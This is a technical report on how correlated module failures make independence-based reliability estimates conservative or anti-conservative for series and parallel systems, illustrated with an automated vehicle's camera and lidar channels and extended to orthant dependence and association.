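# When the assumption of independent module failures overstates risk and when it understates it

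## Module failures, system structure and the meaning of conservative

A basic task in reliability engineering is to calculate a system's failure probability from the failure probabilities of its parts, or modules. The usual method assumes that the modules fail independently, which reduces the calculation to little more than multiplication. MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability* traces the method to wartime Germany, where the first ten V-1 missiles all failed and the developers called in the mathematician Robert Lusser. Lusser derived a product law: if a missile works only when every component works, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities.

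Real modules rarely fail independently. Fog can blind two types of sensor at once, and a planner is more likely to fail when the sensors give it poor data about the road. Multiplying module probabilities as if failures were independent therefore usually gives the wrong risk, and the direction of the error is what matters for safety. If module failures tend to coincide, this method overstates the risk of a system that needs every module to work and understates the risk of a system whose modules back each other up.

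### A vehicle meets a pedestrian

Many automated vehicles divide the work of driving among modules. In the classical division, which *Physical AI* (2026) sets out, perception uses sensor data to estimate the vehicle's position and surroundings. Planning selects actions or trajectories. Control turns the plan into commands to the actuators (steering, throttle, brakes) and corrects deviations. *EvoEye* (2026) contrasts modular systems with end-to-end ones, in which a single model maps sensor observations to driving actions or trajectories. An end-to-end system has no separate planner whose failure probability an engineer could multiply by those of other modules.

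The running example is a modular vehicle with a pedestrian stepping into its lane. The vehicle has two perception channels, one with a camera and one with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Either channel alone can report the pedestrian. The planner must then choose a trajectory that stops short of the pedestrian, and the controller must carry it out.

A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must work, here one encounter with a pedestrian. All probabilities are per demand unless stated otherwise. Comparing them with hourly figures requires knowing how many demands occur per hour.

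On each demand, a module either meets its specification or violates it. The camera channel's specification, for example, might be to report the pedestrian early enough for the vehicle to stop. The *failure event* of module $i$, written $F_i$, is the event that the module violates its specification on a demand, and the *indicator* of that event equals 1 if the module fails and 0 otherwise. This is a simplification because it treats all violations alike. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It avoids a pass/fail threshold for detection distance because such a threshold would count a slightly late detection as a total failure, when in practice the car might still have stopped or at least hit the obstacle more slowly.

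The *marginal failure probability* $p_i$ is the probability that module $i$ fails, averaged over all operating conditions and regardless of what the other modules do. If the camera channel misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 4.2% at night, and one encounter in five happens at night, its marginal failure probability is 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.042 = 0.01. This average hides the difference between day and night, which matters when a second channel also has trouble in the dark. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the same quantity the probability of failure on a randomly selected demand.

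Let the lidar channel have a marginal failure probability of 0.02. The two channels fail *independently* if the probability that both fail is exactly the product of the two marginals:

$$P(F_1 \cap F_2) = p_1 p_2$$

If the failures are independent, learning that the camera has missed this pedestrian leaves the lidar's failure probability at 0.02. Independence is a strong condition, and some modellers rule it out from the start. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that the driving policy is at least as likely to fail after a perception failure as after a correct and timely detection.

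*Correlation* measures the departure from independence. For two failure indicators it is

$$\rho = \frac{P(F_1 \cap F_2) - p_1 p_2}{\sigma_1\,\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of module $i$'s failure indicator. The numerator is the covariance, the amount by which the probability of joint failure exceeds (or falls short of) the product. The denominator rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose both channels miss the pedestrian on 0.5% of demands. The covariance is then 0.005 − 0.0002 = 0.0048, and the correlation is about 0.34. In this example, that modest-looking correlation means the lidar fails on half of the demands on which the camera fails, compared with 2% of demands overall.

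Two indicator variables are independent if and only if their correlation is zero, which is not true of random variables in general. With three or more modules, checking each pair is not enough, because every pair of failures can be independent even when the failures are not jointly independent.

### Two structures and two products

A *series system* fails if any one of its modules fails. The word "series" comes from electrical circuits and does not refer to the order in which the modules run. A version of the vehicle with a camera but no lidar needs the camera channel, the planner and the controller all to work in order to stop for the pedestrian, so these three form a series system.

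A *parallel system* is a redundant system that fails only if all its modules fail. The camera and lidar channels form a parallel system if a report from either is enough to make the vehicle brake.

A *k-out-of-n system* works if at least $k$ of its $n$ modules work. It is a series system when $k = n$, a parallel system when $k = 1$, and between the two for other values of $k$. BMW's published example has three channels, with camera, lidar and radar, and brakes hard if at least two of them signal for it. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, in NIST's engineering handbook, presents all these structures as building blocks for larger systems.

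Whether a system is series or parallel also depends on the type of failure being counted. The camera–lidar pair is parallel for missed pedestrians, because the system misses a pedestrian only if both channels do. It is a series system for false alarms, because a false detection by either channel makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby draw the same distinction between failures of omission and failures of commission, and note that letting either of two channels trigger the safe action reduces failures of omission but may increase failures of commission.

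The *independence product* is the system failure probability computed as if failures were independent. For a series system one multiplies the probabilities of success and subtracts the result from one:

$$P_{\text{series}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Suppose the camera channel fails with probability 0.01, the planner with probability 0.002 and the controller with probability 0.001. If these failures are independent, the camera-only vehicle succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.998 × 0.999 = 0.98703. It therefore fails with probability 0.01297, or about 13 times in a thousand encounters.

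For a parallel system one multiplies the probabilities of failure:

$$P_{\text{parallel}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

With the camera channel at 0.01 and the lidar channel at 0.02, the product is 0.0002, or two missed pedestrians in ten thousand encounters.

"Multiply the probabilities" can therefore mean two different calculations. In a series system we multiply the modules' success probabilities, so each added module makes the system look less reliable, while in a parallel system we multiply their failure probabilities, so each added module makes it look more reliable. People who call the independence assumption safe or dangerous often have only one of these calculations in mind.

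An engineer can also avoid the independence assumption by using the *union bound*, which is the sum of the module failure probabilities. A series system's failure probability can never exceed this sum, whatever the dependence between its modules. Every system failure involves at least one module failure, so the sum counts it at least once, and it counts a demand on which two modules fail twice. For the camera-only vehicle, the union bound is 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.013, compared with 0.01297 under independence. When module failures are rare, an engineer therefore gains almost nothing by assuming independence in a series system and could simply add the probabilities.

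The sum of the modules' failure probabilities stops being a useful bound when modules fail often. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which studies chains of AI agents, gives the example of four components that each succeed 75% of the time. Their failure probabilities sum to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the chain's probability of success is at least zero.

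Parallel systems have no equally close substitute for the independence assumption. Without information about dependence, the best upper limit on the probability that both channels fail is the smaller of their individual failure probabilities, because they cannot fail together more often than the better one fails at all. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, prescribes this limit for pairs of safety controls unless their independence has been demonstrated. Here the limit is 0.01, the camera's own failure probability. This is fifty times the estimate under independence and includes no reduction for the lidar.

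### What conservative means

In this report, an estimate of a system's failure probability is *conservative* if it is at least the true failure probability, and *anti-conservative* if it is below it. A conservative estimate of reliability is at most the true reliability. These terms depend only on how the estimate compares with the true value, not on the method used or on whether the person who made the estimate meant to be cautious.

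Whether an estimate is conservative does not depend on how accurate it is. A failure probability of 1 is a conservative estimate for every system, but it is uninformative. An anti-conservative estimate can be very close to the truth, though it is still the more dangerous mistake if someone uses it to decide whether a vehicle may drive.

The definition assumes that the marginal failure probabilities are correct. Errors in them are separate from the error introduced by assuming independence, and they need a different remedy. For example, if a test team underestimates the camera's failure probability because it tested only in daylight, the system estimate can be too low even where multiplying the correct probabilities would overstate the risk.

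When failures coincide, one of the two products understates risk and the other overstates it. If both perception channels miss the pedestrian on 0.5% of demands, as above, the true failure probability of the parallel pair is 0.005. The independence product is 0.0002, which is anti-conservative by a factor of 25. For the camera-only vehicle, suppose that half of the planner's failures fall on demands where the camera has also failed, and that the controller is independent of both. The true failure probability is then about 0.0120, and the product of 0.0130 is conservative by about 8%. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove both directions of error for two modules from the sign of the covariance. Both directions would reverse if failures coincided less often than they would under independence.

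Whether multiplying probabilities is conservative also depends on which events they describe. Littlewood and Rushby consider a reactor protection system in which a complex channel A has a backup B simple enough that it may contain no faults. They multiply the probability that A fails on a demand by the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that it contains some fault that could ever make it fail. If both probabilities are known, the product is a conservative bound on the probability that the parallel system fails, because the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, and A's failure on a given demand doesn't affect the probability that B has a fault. They warn that if each channel fails once in a thousand demands, it would be wrong to multiply those failure probabilities and claim one in a million for the pair, because failures of the two channels will generally be positively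 dependent.

### Why engineers multiply

Despite these problems, people multiply module failure probabilities mainly because testing for rare events takes so many trials. If a system has failure probability $p$, the chance that it completes $n$ demands without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about $3/p$ failure-free demands. *R-BED* gives the exact counts as 299 failure-free trials for a limit of 0.01 and 2,995 for a limit of 0.001. Both counts assume that the trials are independent and come from real operating conditions. A limit of one in a million takes about three million failure-free demands, and more are needed if a failure occurs.

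Suppose instead that the system consists of two parallel channels. If each fails less than once in a thousand demands, and they fail independently, the system fails less than once in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,700 failure-free demands per channel, somewhat more than the 2,995 needed for one channel alone, because both limits must hold together. The total is about 7,400 tests instead of three million, and the reduction comes entirely from multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, apply the same reasoning to neural networks that detect other road users, where the reduction can reach a factor of many thousands but disappears almost entirely if the errors correlate.

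In a series system, by contrast, each of three modules must fail no more than about once in three thousand demands to keep their combined failure rate below one in a thousand. Showing this takes more failure-free demands per module than a test of the complete vehicle would. Testing modules separately still has a practical attraction, because a team that replaces its planner would like to keep the test record of its camera. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists among the advantages of modular driving systems that engineers can replace components independently.

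The pressure to multiply failure probabilities is strongest where reliability targets are most extreme. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a test of ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years on average to produce a single failure. The paper then considers three versions of a program that vote, each with a failure probability of one in a million per execution. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in $10^{12}$ executions. At one execution per second, this is roughly $10^{-8}$ per hour, which is too low for any test to measure directly. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the same three versions could have a failure probability per hour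 anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

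## How correlation changes the risk of series and parallel systems

With two modules, a single number separates the independence products from the true risks. It is the covariance of the two failure indicators, $c = P(F_1 \cap F_2) - p_1 p_2$. A parallel pair fails when both modules fail, so its risk follows from rearranging the definition:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + c$$

A series pair fails when either module fails. The union bound, $p_1 + p_2$, counts joint failures twice, so subtracting their probability once gives the exact risk:

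$$P(\text{either fails}) = p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2 - c$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives the two independence products. Any other value of $c$ moves the two risks by the same amount in opposite directions.

The reason is that the two risks always add up to $p_1 + p_2$, the average number of failed modules per demand. Dependence cannot change that average, only how the failures are distributed across demands. In 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, the camera of the running example misses 100 on average and the lidar misses 200, for a total of 300 failures whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, they coincide in 2 encounters, and 298 encounters involve at least one failure. If they coincide in 50 encounters, only 250 involve at least one. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, makes the same point about chains of language-model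 components that classify network traffic and then identify the attack: positive dependence helps such a chain because it concentrates the failures on fewer inputs.

There are four cases, depending on the structure and the sign of $c$:

| | Series system | Parallel system |
|---|---|---|
| $c > 0$: failures tend to coincide | True risk is below the product, which is conservative | True risk is above the product, which is anti-conservative |
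| $c < 0$: failures tend to avoid each other | True risk is above the product, which is anti-conservative | True risk is below the product, which is conservative |

The camera and lidar can fall into two cells of the table at once because they are a parallel system for missed pedestrians and a series system for false alarms. Fog that blinds both sensors makes the vehicle miss more pedestrians than the product of their individual miss rates would predict. A drifting plastic bag that triggers both sensors in the same encounter makes the vehicle brake needlessly once, whereas two separate false alarms would make it brake twice.

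### Why the parallel error is so much larger

Suppose two modules each fail once in 10,000 demands, so $p = 0.0001$, and their failures have a correlation of 0.1. The covariance is the correlation times $p(1-p)$, or about 0.00001. In 100 million demands, each module fails 10,000 times on average. If the failures were independent, they would coincide once. With the correlation, they coincide about 1,001 times, so a parallel system, which fails only when both modules fail, has about 1,000 times the risk calculated under independence. A series system fails when either module fails. The correlation reduces the number of demands with at least one failure from 19,999 to 18,999, so the series risk is about 5% lower than under independence.

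Both changes come from the same 1,000 extra coincidences. In the parallel system they come on top of a single expected coincidence, and in the series system they reduce a total of nearly 20,000. For two modules with the same failure probability $p$ and correlation $\rho$, the two relative errors are

$$\frac{P(\text{both fail})}{p^2} = 1 + \rho\,\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad \frac{\text{reduction in series risk}}{\text{series product}} = \rho\,\frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

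As failures become rarer, the parallel ratio grows without limit while the series reduction settles at $\rho/2$. A correlation of 0.1 gives these values:

| Failure probability of each module | True parallel risk, as a multiple of the product | True series risk, compared with the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.7% lower |
| 0.01 | 10.9 | 5.0% lower |
| 0.001 | about 101 | 5.0% lower |
| 0.0001 | about 1,001 | 5.0% lower |

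Making both modules in a parallel pair ten times more reliable, without changing their correlation, reduces the product of their failure probabilities by a factor of 100 but reduces the true risk of the pair by a factor of only about ten. This is because, given that one module has failed, the other fails with probability $p + \rho(1-p)$, which is close to $\rho$ when failures are rare. At a correlation of 0.1, the backup fails about one time in ten when the system needs it, however rarely it fails overall.

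Assuming independence understates a parallel system's failure probability by a smaller factor when modules fail often. In Li's example, two stages each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.298, the average found in the intrusion-detection pipeline. The correlation raises the probability that both fail from 0.0025 to about 0.0167, a factor of 6.7, and lowers the probability that either fails from 0.0975 to about 0.0833, a reduction of 15%. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a quorum of redundant AI components that fail still more often. The measured association between the components raises the quorum's failure probability by only about 9.6%, to near 0.37.

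A series system fails at least as often as its worst module, and a parallel system fails at most as often as its best one. These limits bound the error from assuming independence. If $n$ modules each fail with probability $p$, the series risk is at least $p$. The estimate that assumes independence is at most $np$, so it can overstate the risk by at most a factor of $n$. The parallel risk is at most $p$ and the estimate is $p^n$, so the estimate can understate the risk by a factor of up to $1/p^{\,n-1}$. Both errors are largest when all the modules fail on exactly the same demands. With three modules at $p = 0.0001$, the series estimate is then too high by a factor of almost 3 and the parallel estimate is too low by a factor of 100 million.

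### Small correlations between unequal modules

The correlation itself can mislead when two modules have different failure probabilities. A correlation of 1 requires both indicators to be equal on every demand, which is impossible if one module fails more often than the other. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) derives the highest possible value from the fact that the joint failure probability cannot exceed the smaller of the two marginals. If module 1 is the one that fails less often, the result simplifies to

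$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \cdot \frac{1-p_2}{p_2}}$$

For the camera at 0.01 and the lidar at 0.02, the maximum correlation is about 0.70. At that correlation, the lidar fails whenever the camera fails. If instead the camera failed once in 10,000 encounters and the lidar once in 100, the maximum would be about 0.0995. The lidar would still miss every pedestrian that the camera missed, but an engineer who measured that correlation might think it low.

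Li advises working with the joint failure probability directly and reporting the correlation only as a description. A tester can put a confidence limit on that probability by counting the demands on which both modules fail. The count can be interpreted directly even when the modules' individual failure probabilities are unequal or close to zero.

### Failures that avoid each other

For rare failures there is very little room for negative dependence. The joint failure probability cannot be less than zero, so $c$ cannot be less than $-p_1 p_2$. If both modules fail with probability $p$, dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives

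$$\rho \ge -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) gives this limit for $p$ up to one half. Above one half, the two modules fail so often that some of their failures must coincide, and the limit becomes $-(1-p)/p$. A correlation of −1 is possible only when $p$ is one half. At $p = 0.0001$, the correlation can range from about −0.0001 to 1.

Some engineered systems could plausibly reach the lower limit. Suppose half of all encounters happen at night, and an ordinary camera misses 2% of pedestrians at night but none by day. A thermal camera misses 2% by day, when the road is as warm as a person, but none at night. Each has a marginal failure probability of 0.01, and they never fail together. Assuming independence gives the parallel pair a failure probability of 0.0001, but the true probability is zero. *Two Concepts of Positive Dependence* (Ahmed, Langberg and colleagues,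 1979) gives an abstract version, in which a fair coin decides which of two variables is zero and which is random. The variables are independent given the coin's result, but their overall covariance is negative because the result affects them in opposite directions.

Kotz and Soong (1977), in *On Measures of Dependence*, regard positive dependence as common among machine parts and negative dependence as typical of biological populations that compete for limited resources. Programs in a vehicle can also compete, for instance for a shared processor. An engineer therefore cannot assume that $c$ is positive, and needs to know how much harm a wrong assumption would do.

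In a series system it does very little. For two modules with $p = 0.0001$, the independence product is 0.00019999. The worst case is failures that never coincide, which gives a risk of 0.0002, so the product is too low by 0.005%. The same reasoning extends to any number of modules through Bonferroni's inequalities, which Li uses to compare partial sums of joint failure probabilities with the true risk of a chain. For independent failures they give

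$$\sum_i p_i - \sum_{i<j} p_i p_j \;\le\; P_{\text{series, independent}} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

The true risk of a series system never exceeds the union bound, which is the sum of the modules' failure probabilities $p_i$. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk by at most the sum of the pairwise products $p_i p_j$, which is never more than half the square of the union bound. If 100 modules each fail once in 10,000 demands, the union bound is 0.01, and the risk calculated by assuming independence is lower by less than 0.00005, or half a percent of the bound.

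When failures are rare, assuming independence can understate the risk of a series system, but only slightly. The union bound, which is the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, never understates it. The bound is exact when no two modules ever fail on the same demand, which is possible whenever the probabilities sum to at most 1. For three modules with the same failure probability $p$, this requires $p$ to be at most one third, a case that Fontana and Semeraro (2025), in *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions*, identify as the strongest possible negative dependence.

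An engineer who wants to claim a series risk below the union bound because failures tend to coincide needs evidence that they do. Li shows that a test of $m$ demands can support such a claim only if it records at least one joint failure, which happens with probability $1 - (1-q)^m$, where $q$ is the joint failure probability. In the example with $p = 0.0001$ and a correlation of 0.1, $q$ is about 0.00001, so a test needs about 300,000 demands to have a 95% chance of recording at least one joint failure. Li also proves that no other valid method can work with far fewer demands. This testing would reduce the estimated risk by at most 5%, and one joint failure would not be enough to establish the full 5%.

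### From two modules to many

For two modules in series or in parallel, the sign of $c$ determines whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk. For larger systems we need a definition of positive dependence that covers more than two variables, and requiring a positive correlation between every pair is too weak.

The usual starting point is Lehmann (1966), in *Some Concepts of Dependence*, which gives three successively stronger definitions for two variables. The weakest is *positive quadrant dependence*. Two random variables $X$ and $Y$ have this property if, for all values $x$ and $y$,

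$$P(X \le x,\; Y \le y) \ge P(X \le x)\,P(Y \le y)$$

The name refers to the four quadrants into which the point $(x, y)$ divides the plane. The inequality concerns the lower-left quadrant, where both variables are small. Kotz and Soong show that it is equivalent to the matching inequality for the upper-right quadrant, where both are large. Small values therefore occur together at least as often as under independence if and only if large values do.

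For failure indicators, which take only the values 0 and 1, the condition reduces to $c \ge 0$. Esary and Proschan (1967), in *Relationships Among Some Notions of Bivariate Dependence*, compare several definitions of positive dependence and point out that all of them are equivalent when each of the two variables has only two values. The definitions differ for variables with more values.

Quadrant dependence gives more information than covariance when a module's performance varies on a scale. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are the delays with which the camera and the lidar report a pedestrian, and a channel fails if its delay exceeds a deadline. If the delays are positively quadrant dependent, the two failure indicators have non-negative covariance whatever deadline the engineer sets for each channel. Positive covariance between the delays does not guarantee this. Kotz and Soong give Hoeffding's formula,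 which expresses the covariance as the integral, over all pairs of thresholds, of the joint probability minus the product of the individual probabilities. The integral can be positive even if this difference is negative at the deadlines the engineer sets.

With three or more variables, the quadrants become *orthants*, the regions in which each variable lies above or below its own threshold. The equivalence between small values and large values then breaks down. de Amo, García-Fernández and Úbeda-Flores (2025), in *Directional ρ-coefficients*, accordingly distinguish positive upper orthant dependence from positive lower orthant dependence. For failure indicators, the two halves are:

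- **Joint failure (upper orthant).** The modules in any group all fail together at least as often as under independence: $P(\text{all in the group fail}) \ge \prod p_i$.
- **Joint success (lower orthant).** The modules in any group all work together at least as often as under independence: $P(\text{all in the group work}) \ge \prod (1-p_i)$.

Here, *positive orthant dependence* means both halves, though Ahmed and colleagues use the term for the upper half alone. Their variables are typically lifetimes, for which large values mean that every part survives, so the upper half concerns success. When the variables are failure indicators, the upper half concerns failure.

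If the joint-failure half holds, the independence product for a parallel system never overstates the risk. If the joint-success half holds, the independence product for a series system never understates the risk, because a series system works only when all its modules work. An argument that establishes one half does not establish the other.

### Positive correlations that do not settle the risk

Applied to pairs, each half of orthant dependence implies that every pairwise correlation is non-negative. The converse is false, as two short examples from Ahmed and colleagues show. In terms of modules, let modules 1 and 2 fail independently, each with probability one half.

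In both examples, every pair of modules is independent. In the first, module 3 fails if and only if exactly one of modules 1 and 2 fails. The number of failures is always zero or two, so the three modules never all fail together, whereas under full independence they would do so one time in eight. The joint-failure half of the claim therefore does not hold. In the second, module 3 fails if and only if modules 1 and 2 both fail or both work. The number of failures is always one or three, so at least one module fails on every demand and the joint-success half does not hold.

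These examples have pairwise correlations of exactly zero, which might make them look like borderline cases. Li's counterexample uses positive ones. It consists of two joint distributions, called law A and law B here, for three modules that each fail with probability 0.5. Under both laws, every pair fails together with probability 0.27, compared with 0.25 under independence. All the correlations therefore equal 0.08. Li specifies how many modules fail and makes every combination with that number of failures equally likely:

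| | Independence | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module fails | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Exactly one fails | 0.375 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Exactly two fail | 0.375 | 0.69 | 0 |
| All three fail (parallel risk) | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| At least one fails (series risk) | 0.875 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Testing modules singly or in pairs cannot distinguish the two laws. Under law A, a given module fails with probability 0.69 × 2/3 + 0.04 = 0.5, and both modules in a given pair fail with probability 0.69 × 1/3 + 0.04 = 0.27. Under law B, a given module fails with probability 0.69 × 1/3 + 0.27 = 0.5, and both modules in a given pair fail with probability 0.27, because two modules never fail without the third.

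Law A satisfies the joint-success half but violates the joint-failure half, since all three modules fail together with probability 0.04 instead of at least 0.125. Both independence products overstate the risk under law A, even though positive correlation is supposed to make the parallel product too low. Law B satisfies the joint-failure half but violates the joint-success half, since all three modules work together with probability only 0.04. Both products understate the risk under law B. An engineer who checked that every pair of failures was positively correlated might conclude that the series product of 0.875 was safe, but the series system would actually fail with probability 0.96.

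With two modules, the series and parallel products always err in opposite directions. With three, they can err in the same direction, and inclusion–exclusion shows why. Write $t$ for the probability that all three modules fail, $p$ for the failure probability of each module and $q$ for the joint failure probability of each pair. Then

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 3p - 3q + t$$

Once the pairs are fixed, only $t$ can vary, and raising it raises the series and parallel risks by the same amount. Law B's $t$ and series risk are both 0.23 higher than law A's.

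Li also derives the full range of $t$. In this example $t$ cannot be more than 0.27, because three modules cannot fail together more often than two of them do. It also cannot be less than 0.04. Module 1 fails on half of all demands, and it fails together with module 2 on 0.27 of demands and with module 3 on 0.27. These add up to 0.54, so all three must fail together on at least 0.04 of demands. Laws A and B are therefore the two ends of the range, and every series risk from 0.73 to 0.96 is compatible with the same pairwise data. Li proves that both products err in the expected directions if the failure indicators are associated, which is a stronger property than positive correlation of every pair. Neither law A nor law B can have this property.

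### Three modules with rare failures

A failure probability of one half is far higher than a vehicle maker would accept in a perception channel. When failures are rare, the counterexample is much weaker for series systems but just as strong for parallel ones.

In a series system of three equally reliable modules, $t$ cannot exceed $q$, so the risk is at most $3p - 2q$. Li recommends a more general version of this bound for longer chains. It starts from the union bound and subtracts the joint failure probabilities of just enough pairs to link all the modules without forming a loop. Subtracting every pair can underestimate the risk. If three modules always fail together, the union bound and the sum over the three pairs are both $3p$, so the subtraction gives zero when the true risk is $p$.

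Comparing $3p - 2q$ with the independence product, $3p - 3p^2 + p^3$, shows that the series product is certain to be conservative if every pair has the same correlation and that correlation is at least $p/2$. In Li's example, $p/2$ is 0.25 and the correlation is only 0.08, so this condition does not rule out law B. At $p = 0.0001$, a correlation of 0.00005 is enough. Below that value, the product can be too low, but by no more than $3p^2$, or three in 100 million.

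The parallel system has no such protection. In one of the extreme cases that Fontana and Semeraro derive, exactly two of the three modules fail whenever any do, and each of the three pairs fails with probability $p/2$. When failures are rare, every pairwise correlation is close to 0.5, but the parallel system never fails because one module always works. This could happen if each pair of perception channels shared one part that the third channel did not use, all failures came from those shared parts, and no two of the parts ever failed on the same demand.

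Now suppose that one part serves all three channels and fails with probability $p/2$, and that each channel also fails on its own with probability $p/2$, never at the same time as any other failure. Each channel still fails with probability $p$, and each pair still fails together with probability $p/2$, so the correlations are the same as before. But all three channels now fail together with probability $p/2$. At $p = 0.0001$ this is 0.00005, which is 50 million times the one in a trillion obtained by assuming independence. Engineers whose test records track only two channels at a time cannot tell this system from one that never loses all three.

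## Association and the inequalities of Esary, Proschan and Walkup

Test records for pairs of modules do not determine the risk of a three-module system. Records for triples likewise do not determine the risk of a four-module system, and nobody can test every group in a large system. To know whether the independence products are too high or too low, an engineer needs a property that covers all groups at once and follows from how the system is built. One such property is association, which Esary, Proschan and Walkup defined in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, an October 1966 report of the Boeing Scientific Research Laboratories.

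Boeing hired Frank Proschan to work on quality management and reliability but left him plenty of room for research, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*. In 1963 Esary and Proschan proved a lower bound on system reliability, the minimal cut bound, for components that fail independently and are not repaired. The 1966 report was meant to extend this bound to repaired components by using association. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*, published in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1967, gave the general theory.

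### The definition

Esary and colleagues begin with two random variables $S$ and $T$ and compare three requirements. The weakest is that $S$ and $T$ have non-negative covariance. A stronger one is that $f(S)$ and $g(T)$ have non-negative covariance for all non-decreasing functions $f$ and $g$. The strongest lets $f$ and $g$ each depend on both variables, and it extends directly to any number of them. Random variables $T_1, \dots, T_n$ are *associated* if

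$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(T_1,\dots,T_n),\; g(T_1,\dots,T_n)\big) \ge 0$$

for all functions $f$ and $g$ that are non-decreasing in each argument and for which the covariance exists.

Let $X_i$ be the failure indicator of module $i$. A function of the indicators is non-decreasing if a further module failure can never lower its value. Examples are the number of failed modules, the repair bill, and the failure indicator of any *coherent system*, meaning a system that a further module failure can never repair. Association of the failure indicators therefore means that, for any two coherent systems built from these modules, even two that share some of them, learning that one has failed never makes the failure of the other less likely.

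Covariance alone guarantees much less when a variable has more than two values. Suppose an obstruction delays both the camera and the lidar by a full second in one encounter out of ten. In the rest, only one sensor is late, by a tenth of a second, and each is late equally often. The two delays have a covariance of about 0.079, which is positive because of the shared long delays. But if the vehicle can tolerate no delay, each channel fails with probability 0.55 and both fail with probability 0.1, far below the 0.30 that independence would give. The function "1 if the delay is above zero" is non-decreasing, so this case fails the second requirement, which Ahmed and colleagues list as equivalent to positive quadrant dependence.

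### Yes-or-no functions are enough

The definition covers every non-decreasing function, but checking the non-decreasing functions that take only the values 0 and 1 is enough, because any non-decreasing function with finitely many values is a constant plus a sum of such functions with positive weights. For example, the number of failed modules among three is the sum of the indicators of "at least one", "at least two" and "all three".

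In general, let $f$ take the values $f_1 < f_2 < \dots < f_k$, and let $\Gamma_i$ equal 1 when $f$ is at least $f_i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f = f_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} (f_i - f_{i-1})\,\Gamma_i$$

Each $\Gamma_i$ is non-decreasing because $f$ is. Writing $g$ in the same way, with steps $\Delta_j$, gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,g) = \sum_{i,j} (f_i - f_{i-1})(g_j - g_{j-1})\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Gamma_i, \Delta_j)$$

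Because all the weights are positive, every pair of non-decreasing functions $f$ and $g$ has non-negative covariance if every pair of binary non-decreasing functions does. The 1967 paper proves the same result for variables with infinitely many values.

For two modules, only six such functions exist. They are the constant 0, "both fail", "module 1 fails", "module 2 fails", "at least one fails" and the constant 1. Whenever one binary function $\Gamma$ never exceeds another, $\Delta$, their product is just $\Gamma$, and so

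$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Gamma,\Delta) = E[\Gamma]\,(1 - E[\Delta]) \ge 0$$

This settles every pair on the list except "module 1 fails" and "module 2 fails", neither of which contains the other. Two failure indicators are therefore associated if and only if their covariance is non-negative. The underlying reason, as Molnar (2026) explains in *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support*, is that once the marginal probabilities are fixed, a two-by-two table has one degree of freedom left, which determines the sign of every measure of positive association.

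Cross-multiplying the counts tests whether two failures are associated. In the running example, both channels miss the pedestrian in 50 of 10,000 encounters, only the camera does in 50, only the lidar does in 150, and neither does in 9,750. The failures are associated because 50 × 9,750 is at least 50 × 150.

The list grows to 20 functions with three modules, 168 with four and 7,581 with five. A single negative covariance between functions on the list refutes association, and laws A and B of the previous section are both not associated for this reason. Under both laws, each of three modules fails with probability 0.5 and each pair fails together with probability 0.27. Under law A, the events "module 1 fails" and "modules 2 and 3 both fail" occur together with probability 0.04, although the product of their probabilities is 0.135. Under law B, the covariance of these events is positive, but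 "module 1 fails" and "module 2 or module 3 fails" occur together with probability 0.27, which is less than the product of their probabilities, 0.365.

Checking every pair of the 7,581 functions against test data would take too long, so in practice engineers establish association by building it up from simpler variables.

### How association carries over

The argument relies on five facts, which Esary and colleagues prove for variables with finitely many values. Huseby and Dahl give short versions of most of the proofs in *STK3405*, lecture slides from the University of Oslo.

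*Any subset of a set of associated variables is associated.* A function of the subset is also a function of the whole set that ignores the remaining variables, so the definition already covers it.

*A single variable is associated.* This sounds empty, but it means that two non-decreasing functions of the same variable $T$ always have non-negative covariance. Let $T'$ be an independent draw from the same distribution, such as the value of $T$ on some other demand. If $T$ is larger than $T'$, then neither $f(T) - f(T')$ nor $g(T) - g(T')$ is negative, and if $T$ is smaller, neither is positive. Their product is never negative, and its expected value is

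$$E\big[(f(T)-f(T'))(g(T)-g(T'))\big] = 2E[f(T)g(T)] - 2E[f(T)]E[g(T)] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f(T),g(T))$$

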